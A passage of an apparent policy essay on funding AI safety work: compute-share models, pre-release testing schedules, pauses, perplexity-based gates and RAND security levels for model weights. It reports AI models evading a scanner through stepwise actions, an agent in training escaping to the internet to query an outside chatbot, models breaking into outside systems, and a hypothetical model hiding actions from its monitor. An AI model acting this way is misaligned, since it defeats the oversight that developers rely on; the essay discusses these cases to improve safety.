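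Adjustable rules are better in principle, but someone has to design how they adjust. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" AI means in practice, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a good one first. The advantage of a fixed share is that a lab can adopt it next month and an auditor can check it.

### Costing the work instead

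A lab could also calculate the safety share from the work it needs to do. It would list what it needs to establish before release, estimate the chip-hours, people and weeks for each item, and add a reserve for problems that the tests uncover. Bengio and colleagues support this approach too. Besides the one-third share, they ask developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The lab can estimate the resources needed to fill each gap in the evidence.

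The resulting budget grows with the danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so a weak model needs little safety work and a strong one may need more than any of the proposed percentages would provide. Estimating the work also gives the lab a reason to delay. If the listed work takes ten weeks and the schedule allows six, managers can see the shortfall before release, which they could not do from a percentage.

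This method is weak because the lab writes its own list. A company in a hurry can leave out an expensive test as easily as it can relabel a project. The method also works only for tasks that people know how to do, because there is no obvious way to budget for research that needs a breakthrough. Bengio and colleagues say that some of the problems may need breakthroughs and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

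A limit on risk goes one step further, because it lets the lab find the least burdensome way to meet it. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk below 1 percent per month, which still allows about 11 percent over a year. They think this would be the ideal system if independent assessors could estimate the risk well. Labs would then have a reason to adopt safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. But the assessments would be subjective, and a careless or malicious government could abuse them.

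A lab setting its budget now should estimate the resources needed for known safety work and reserve a minimum share for research whose needs nobody can estimate. If the known work alone would use up the whole safety allocation, the allocation is too small, whatever other labs are doing.

### A model of who should pay

None of these methods determines whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare these two options. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six months. Throughout the period, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

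Progress in capability depends on the compute that research gets:

pace = φ × (x × K)^½

Here x is the research share, K is the lab's total compute, and φ is the current model's productivity as a research tool. φ rises tenfold over the period. Because the exponent is one half, halving the research share slows a lab by only 29 percent. Continued growth in the lab's compute limits the delay to 4.1 months.

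The danger in the risk model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which has two sources. State risk builds up every month that an AI of a given capability is in use, because the AI has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger AI is dangerous however long it takes. Slower progress increases state risk but doesn't change step risk.

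Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

In this equation, h sets the state risk and k sets the step risk at the current level of capability. At the 5 percent share, the lab learns fast enough to halve all later hazard about every eight months. Slower progress therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback, because the lab has more time to learn before it reaches each dangerous level.

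In Gan's approach, a regulator limits how much value customers may lose, which Gan calls the service budget, and then looks for the lowest risk within that limit, without putting a value on catastrophe. The main case allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that stands for a rival catching up. The value to customers grows with the square root of their compute, so each further chip taken from them reduces that value by more than the one before.

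### Moving five points

Suppose the lab doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent. If the extra compute comes from capability research, that share falls from 50 to 45 percent and the pace falls by about 5 percent, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. If it comes from customers, their share falls from 45 to 40 percent, so they lose about 11 percent of their compute, but the pace doesn't change. Gan doesn't report this case, but these results follow from the equations.

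| | Customers pay | Capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability progress | Unchanged | 5% slower |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Customers' compute before the end | 11% less | Unchanged |
| Value lost by customers | 5.7% | About 11%, or 6% if they can't use the compute that research frees at the end |
| Probability of catastrophe | From 75% to about 65% | From 75% to about 63% |

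Most of the benefit is the same in both columns because it comes from the additional safety research. Taking the compute from capability research lowers the risk a little further by giving the lab more time to learn. But it can also hurt customers more, even though they keep all their chips, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period is over.

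The next table uses the pace equation to estimate roughly what the public proposals would do at Dean and Larsen's example lab, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other R&D. It assumes that all the compute a rule requires comes from capability research, that an 18-month takeoff period starts at once, and that one third of the R&D budget means one third of R&D compute.

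| Proposal | Capability research afterwards | Pace at the start, compared with before | Delay by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of R&D for safety (Bengio and colleagues) | 45% | 84% | 2 months |
| 25% of compute for safety (ptd) | 43% | 82% | 2 months |
| 15% cap on capability research (Dean and Larsen) | 15% | 48% | 9 months |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety (Lifland and colleagues) | 5% | 28% | 17 months |

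Nine months is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year, so their figure looks reasonable if research responds to compute in roughly this way. The two minimum shares hardly slow the lab. The reason to support them is the safety research they make possible, since gaining time requires a cap.

The effect of a constant cap fades, because 15 percent of a growing stock is a growing number of chips. If compute doubles every six months, the example lab would have as many chips for capability research after 13 months as it had before the cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that the growth rate of compute matters more than its level. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The evidence comes from only two families of older models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which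 the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. If the result holds more widely, a lasting slowdown would need a cap that tightens as labs add chips.

### The funding threshold

Whether the next bit of safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how many research chips can switch to serving customers as soon as the takeoff period ends. If all of them can, the customers' share of compute jumps to 95 percent, and every week of delay postpones that jump. If none of them can, for example because the lab built them for training, the share stays at 45 percent and customers lose much less from a delay.

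Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5 percent. Taking compute for safety from customers means a smaller loss than taking it from capability research only if customers will get more than that share of compute after the takeoff period. The figure applies to a lab that has already used its whole 11.5 percent service budget to move compute from customers to safety, which raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and leaves customers with 35.2 percent.

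A more ambitious safety programme raises the threshold. As customers lose more compute, what they have left becomes more valuable, while the loss from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way. With a service budget of about 30 percent, the threshold reaches 95 percent. Beyond that point, taking compute from capability research loses less value even if customers could use every chip it frees. So a lab may have good reason to spare its research if it plans a small increase, but not if it plans a very large one.

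### The case for spending early

Gan finds that the timing of the lab's safety research matters a great deal. Knowledge reduces every hazard that comes after it, so gaining it earlier protects against more of the danger. Adding one percentage point to the safety share also takes far fewer chips from customers in the first month than in the last, because the lab has eight times as many chips at the end of the 18 months as at the start.

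The best schedule that Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5 percent halfway through the gains in capability. That first half takes up most of the calendar time, because progress speeds up so much that a lab at full speed reaches the halfway point only around month 15 of 18.

With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 58 percent. With the early schedule it falls to 51 percent, while customers give up just as much and capability is not delayed. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. At this budget, letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers these probabilities by less than one more percentage point. Still, at 51 percent the lab would be slightly more likely than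 not to lose control of its AI, so even the best schedule would hardly justify going ahead.

### How much depends on the inputs

All these results follow from inputs that Gan assumed or borrowed, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 percent probability and the judgment that more time for safety could lower it to 40 percent both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and chose the productivity of safety research in the model to reproduce it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

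The productivity of safety research matters more than any other number for deciding whether additional safety compute is worth having. Gan varied it while holding the underlying hazards fixed and the safety share at 14.5 percent. With safety research a quarter as productive, the additional compute lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point, from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. With research one and a half times as productive, it lowers the probability by 20 points, from 51 to 31 percent. A lab that wants to justify a large safety share should therefore use some of it to find out which kinds of safety research work.

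The case for using safety compute early relies on two further assumptions. The first is that knowledge keeps its value as models improve. Methods that work on today's models may fail on much stronger ones, and a lab that had used most of its safety compute early would have little left for the models that matter most. Gan tested a version in which early knowledge loses half of its protective effect by the end. A constant 14.5 percent share still helped, lowering the probability from 87 to 77 percent, but early research has a smaller advantage over later research under this assumption.

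The second assumption is that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips. Under this assumption, the lab learns no more from a 5 percent share in month 18 than in month 1, although the share then contains eight times as many chips. This is hard to believe for experiments that need large models. If learning also grows with the square root of the lab's total compute, one of the two reasons for spending early disappears. The other remains, because less danger lies ahead as time passes, so later learning can prevent less of it.

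Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger instead continues at its final rate and fades only as knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe in the model is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with the larger safety share. The funding threshold barely changes, however, so the level of danger affects who should fund safety much less than it affects whether the funding will help.

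Who should give up the compute does depend on how much is lost by slowing research. At the 11.5 percent budget, capability research should give it up if research uses more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, and customers should if research uses less than 42 percent, whatever happens to research's chips later. Dean and Larsen's example lab is right at the upper limit. Anthropic may be above it, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work. Based on these accounts, Gan concludes that additional safety compute should come from capability research.

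The exponent in the pace equation matters just as much. If it is below 0.31, the compute should come from research, because cutting research hardly slows progress, but if it is above 0.85, cutting research slows progress enough that the compute should come from customers instead. The evidence doesn't settle the exponent's value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for a closely related quantity, how far insight can make up for a lack of experiments in AI research.

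The value of customers' compute is also uncertain. If it levels off faster than the square root, the threshold rises steeply and the compute for safety should come from research. If it levels off more slowly, that compute should come from customers instead. Short-run studies of how customers respond to prices suggest that the value levels off very fast. Together, the evidence on Anthropic's spending and on customers' demand leans towards taking compute from capability research. A lab that would rather take it from customers should have to show that its own figures differ.

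If safety research also speeds up capability, customers get better models sooner, so the same service budget allows more safety research. Gan compared fixed allocations chosen before anyone knows how safety research works. With the 11.5 percent budget and freed chips that can all serve customers, a lab that didn't know about this side effect would do less safety research than the budget allowed, which could raise the probability of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points. A lab that excludes all dual-effect research from its safety budget to keep its accounts strict could make the same mistake.

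## The safety work and time to complete before release

A lab needs a list of its safety work before it can estimate the resources that work requires. OpenAI's procedure is a useful starting point because it ties most of the items to one of three stages, which are research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

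### What the work needs

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. They require specialists in those fields, realistic systems to attack, and a version of the model with lowered safeguards, since a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it. They can also take a lot of compute, because a model that fails at first may succeed after many attempts or with better tools. A lab that allowed few attempts, gave the model no tools or tested only an early version probably skimped on testing. The tests also take time. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and confirmed the rating on September 1, so confirming the rating for this one field took more than three weeks.

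An alignment assessment examines how the model behaves when it could do something its developers wouldn't want. It requires researchers who can interpret the model's reasoning, many simulated situations, and enough chips to run long tasks in them. OpenAI looks for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of employees' work with its coding assistant, Codex, to see what the new model would do. OpenAI also checks how easy the model is to monitor, because cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

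Short tests are a sign of an under-resourced assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that got around a scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. Earlier tests had missed such failures, which OpenAI discovered when employees used the model. It withdrew the model from internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions.

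Safeguards require engineers, examples of misuse for training classifiers, and testers who spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards. They also need chips for as long as customers use the model, so the budget for chips must continue after release. OpenAI gives employees the new model with the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public will get, which gives it a chance to find faults before launch. It is a bad sign if a lab has tested a classifier only separately from the model it protects, or won't disclose how long the testers had.

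Monitoring internal use is expensive and requires people on call. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, a cost the company doesn't pass directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under a rule from August 2026, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. On September 20, an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The alert may not have had top priority, in which case the 30-minute rule didn't apply. OpenAI's new central control can halt a model's output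 within 35 seconds of an order, but it is of little use if nobody gives the order for hours. An outsider should therefore ask how long staff take to act on alerts, as well as how much activity the monitor covers.

Outside testers need access to the model early enough for their findings to change it, and they need help from some of the lab's staff. OpenAI used outside testers for GPT-4o, released in 2024. According to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had access for several months to versions from different stages of training. Access that lasts a few days, or covers only the finished product with every safeguard on, is much less useful.

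A safety case draws on all this evidence, so the lab should start drafting it early and finish it last. The work needs few chips but many hours from senior staff, including people assigned to find flaws in the argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is difficult to foresee. A weak case often relies on what the model can't yet do, so the argument no longer holds when the next model arrives. For example, METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited.

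Finally, the lab needs to reserve staff, chips and time for fixing the problems that tests find. This reserve is the easiest item to cut because it has no assigned task until something fails. If the lab has already committed the reserved chips to training its next model, they won't be available for fixes. The lab may also need those chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand after Astra's launch was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

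### A schedule worked backwards

The schedule below is for an imaginary lab with a million H100-equivalents. All the quantities are invented except the 20 percent that monitoring adds to the compute it covers, which is the overhead at OpenAI. The lab's employees use 100,000 chips to run the new model, so monitoring takes another 20,000.

| Weeks before release | Work | Staff | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
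| 24 to 16 | Build tests and first classifiers; agree terms with outside testers | 40 | 5,000 |
| 16 to 14 | Test alignment and ease of monitoring before employees use the model | 25 | 5,000 |
| 14 to 0 | Monitor employees' use | 15 | 20,000 |
| 12 to 7 | Test dangerous capabilities and alignment on a nearly final version | 60 | 10,000 |
| 12 to 7 | Support outside testers | 10 | 2,000 |
| 7 to 3 | Reserve for fixing what the tests find | 60 | 30,000 |
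| 3 to 1 | Repeat the main tests on the final model with its safeguards | 50 | 10,000 |
| 1 to 0 | Finish the safety case and decide | 15 | 0 |

The schedule is planned backward from the last row. The people who decide on the release need a week with the complete evidence, so the repeat tests have to end a week before release. Those tests take two weeks and are only useful once the lab has stopped changing the model. They follow four weeks of repairs, which follow five weeks of full tests. The lab therefore needs a nearly final model 12 weeks before release.

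The whole list takes about 2.2 percent of the lab's compute over the 24 weeks, and more than half of that is monitoring. It doesn't include open-ended safety research, which is the reason to set aside a larger share. The figures are made up, but the calculation shows how a lab could meet a generous compute target and still rush its tests. Suppose managers want to release the model six weeks after the nearly final version is ready. Even if they drop the four reserve weeks, they still have to cut two weeks from the tests. Extra chips would speed up the automated tests but not a biologist's three-week experiment.

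Some choices come much earlier than week 24. For example, developers can rephrase harmful material in the pretraining data, but only before the model learns from it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite earlier evidence that such changes can make models substantially safer. Their own experiments keep the data the same and introduce the changes after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. They study the timing partly because further fine-tuning can easily undo aligned behavior. A lab that leaves all its safety training to the end would have to start another run to try the early options.

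### A test fails two weeks before launch

Suppose the repeat tests show, two weeks before the planned release, that users can get past the misuse classifier by spreading a dangerous request over a long conversation. The four-week reserve has already run out. Engineers need two weeks to improve the classifier, testers need two weeks to repeat their attacks, and the final decision takes another week. This adds up to five weeks of work with only two weeks left, so the release moves back by three weeks.

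A fault in the model itself takes longer to fix. If the tests show that the model hides some of its actions from the monitor, the lab might need three weeks to retrain it. Retraining can change other behavior, so the lab can't rely on the earlier results and has to repeat the five weeks of full tests, the two weeks of final tests and the week for the decision. Including retraining, this takes 11 weeks, and the launch is nine weeks late.

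If testing finds a serious failure, managers under pressure will look for something faster than fixing it before release. A restricted release is sometimes reasonable. OpenAI already limits some of its strongest cyber and biology capabilities to vetted specialists. The lab could also release the model without the tools that make the failure dangerous. Raising the threshold for blocking release after seeing the result, or promising to fix the failure after launch, is much harder to defend. To make these choices less likely, the lab should write down before testing starts which results would block a release and who can grant an exception.

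Someone also has to use the authority to delay a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, Zico Kolter has testified that the OpenAI board's safety committee, which he chairs, formally requested model delays twice. But the campaign worries that the nonprofit overseeing OpenAI may lack the staff and access to oversee it properly. It is hard for a committee to object to a launch if it learns of failed tests only from the managers who want to go ahead.

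### What alignment training achieves

When a model fails an alignment test, the quickest fix is to train it on examples that resemble the test. In experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that this improved the test score but not the results of separate audits (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). A lab that used its reserve this way would pass the test but leave the model largely unchanged.

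Other training did carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The test required the model to act rather than give advice, so it can't simply have memorized the right responses. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

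Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging general assessment in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found a few methods that worked well on particular older models. Those methods may not work as well on the next model.

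Two labs can therefore use the same number of chip-hours for alignment training and get very different results. Before spending more on this training, a lab should pay for audits that differ from its usual tests, and keep them hidden from the people who design the training. It can then drop methods that only improve scores on the usual tests. The audits cost little compared with a large training run, and without them the lab can't tell whether a larger alignment budget would achieve anything.

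### How long labs have taken

OpenAI said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished. Cristina Criddle reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for evaluations. Some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

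That reply is partly convincing. Some of the six months in 2023 went into building tests that a lab can now reuse, and a small update to an existing model needs less work than a new generation. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

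The timing for Astra in 2026 lies between these examples. OpenAI had released the model by September 11, at most five weeks after finding that it might warrant a Critical rating and at most ten days after confirming that rating. These intervals don't measure the total effort, because testing had started before August 7 and OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its safeguards. But OpenAI seems to have had little time to deal with surprises once it knew which safeguards the model required.

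OpenAI now publishes capability and safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a release. Before releasing its most advanced models, it runs automated attacks on them. For its most capable models, it adds outside tests and reviews alerts from employees' use to look for changes in behavior. To judge the results in any lab's card, readers need the dates of each test, the version tested and how much time outside testers had. Without these details, they can't tell whether a good result came from a month of attacks or an afternoon.

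### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its development several times in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Many other jobs had to wait for more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. It said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

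OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behavior and the safeguards. In August it gave no date for resuming. The escape to an outside chatbot led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It used the time to find the cause and add two independent layers of blocking. All these pauses followed an incident or a worrying result, when a pause is easiest to justify inside a company.

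Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies should slow down enough to get through this period safely. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

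The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures gain. According to Lifland, the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the delayed run can then start with the better methods.

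The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic continues it, because each new model helps build the next and the wait interrupts that process. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If that rule started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, the estimated delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates come from a forecasting model and have wide margins of error.

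The six weeks can still be useful even if they delay dangerous capabilities only briefly. If engineers use them to close a security hole or fix a flaw in the training plan, the next model will be safer whenever it arrives. But the announcement describes the time set aside, not the results. To show what the time achieved, Anthropic could publish a list of the work it wanted to finish before January, then report which items it had completed by the time pretraining began.

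### Tying progress to safety milestones

A gate is a rule that a lab may not take its next step until it has met a safety condition. OpenAI's reviews between research, internal use and release are gates. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. Unlike a fixed-length pause, a gate gives the lab a reason to finish the safety work, because finishing it ends the wait.

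*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, extends this to several companies. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other companies, which pause related work. They all resume only after the danger has been analyzed and precautions are in place. This would reduce the fear of losing ground to rivals, but the rivals have to agree to it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary joint pause with staff, and Siddiqui noted that it might be difficult to reach agreement with competitors.

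The condition for passing a gate is hard to define. If a developer must present a convincing safety case, someone has to judge whether it is convincing, and Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. His group prefers caps on R&D compute as the main way to slow development.

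OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a gate with a measurable trigger in November 2026. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave it, and then averages the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

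N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity, the term Pachocki prefers, is the exponential of the loss. He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

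A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it also accounts for gains from more efficient training. Those gains may be large. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This change matters when labs choose a limit, because OpenAI would have taken more than two years at the earlier rate to reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss, but would take less than four months at the recent rate. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the trend is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

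Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered in December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect anything the model learns later from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his examples, with scores on a capability index in the last column.

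| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, yet o3 is 12 points ahead of it. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss could have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years.

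Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would respond to a limit. They could shift the measured perplexity by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so seem weaker than it was. A limit could also push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent in training got out to the internet, makes that a reasonable worry.

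The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and wanted other measurements alongside it. Larsen and colleagues think that even a simple version, in which labs train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They also think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case.

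Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would share the data with OpenAI and others. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the best of these to use as a gate, because a lab can compare it directly with its existing monitoring. If the new model gets past the monitor in tests, the lab should improve the monitor before employees start using the model, whatever the model's pretraining loss.

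## Securing model weights and internal systems

A lab can delay a release to fix a fault in its monitoring, but it can't recall stolen weights. Labs save copies of a model throughout pretraining, so they have something worth stealing long before the model is finished.

Using a stolen model is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. These are chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train. The thief can run the model without the lab's classifiers and fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A copy stolen halfway through development may never have learned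 to refuse them.

RAND cites two leaks to illustrate that the loss of model weights is permanent. Meta's language model LLaMA spread online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 leaked in early 2024. A leaked model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it remains just as capable.

A lab therefore has to fund protection before it knows how dangerous the model will be. When early tests in August 2026 suggested that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI scaled up its testing of the security controls. This could protect Astra from then on, but it couldn't have undone any theft in June. Anthropic chose a better order when it delayed its next pretraining run, partly to improve security.

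### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the scale people now use to compare the security of AI labs. It describes five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines each security level (SL) as the protection needed to stop one kind. RAND consulted 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The last column of the table gives examples of the measures each level adds to the ones below it.

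| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic tools that nearly every technology company has |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Prompt software updates, managed work devices, strong login checks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, and interfaces that let staff use weights without copying them |
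| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, tight limits on outgoing data, thorough supplier checks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate secure facilities and networks, specially designed hardware |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is larger than it looks. RAND collected 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, and judged that eight are probably beyond the first three kinds of attacker but within reach of a state. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states. RAND also thought its assessment might understate the threat, since most advanced operations never become public. Experts can therefore assess a lab's claim that it can stop criminals with much more certainty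 than a claim that it can stop states.

Nobody can reach SL5, the top security level, in the months before a release. SL5 means only that security "could plausibly" defeat the strongest attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements. It has 43 controls and aims for labs to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version covers facilities, hardware and workforce, which a lab has to plan years ahead.

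The Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the standard, wants labs to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Their approach would let a lab build the expensive foundations now and delay the most disruptive working rules until a model needs them. The lab would still have to recognise that need six months in advance, and OpenAI had much less warning with Astra.

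The highest security levels also slow a lab down, and a lab that accepts the delay alone gives its rivals an advantage. This is a good argument for requiring the same level of every frontier lab. IFP's 2025 proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme beyond weights. It sets out 44 ways to steal the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, along with five matching security levels. A lab can keep weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. Strong protection for the current model's weights may therefore do little to stop a rival from learning how to train the next one.

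Outsiders have to estimate where frontier companies stand on this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most are between SL2 and SL3 and acknowledges that this information isn't public.

Labs usually describe their security using their own scales. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls. The standard protected against criminal groups and most employees, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. It is closest to SL3, but protects less against insiders.

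### What the main measures cost

The first step is to reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights. RAND points out that most uses don't require such access. An engineer can send a job to a protected system and get the result back without having a copy of the weights. The lab has to pay engineers to build that system, and researchers lose time when it doesn't support their work. Interpretability researchers may be affected most, because they study what happens inside the model. If a lab restricts access without building tools for them, it will understand its model less well.

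Limits on outgoing data are effective because frontier weights are so large. RAND put their size in the terabytes in 2024. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. Suppose the servers running one copy of the model produce 5,000 tokens a second for customers. At about four bytes per token, this comes to 20 kilobytes a second. If the lab limited those servers' total outgoing data to that rate, copying the weights would take about three years.

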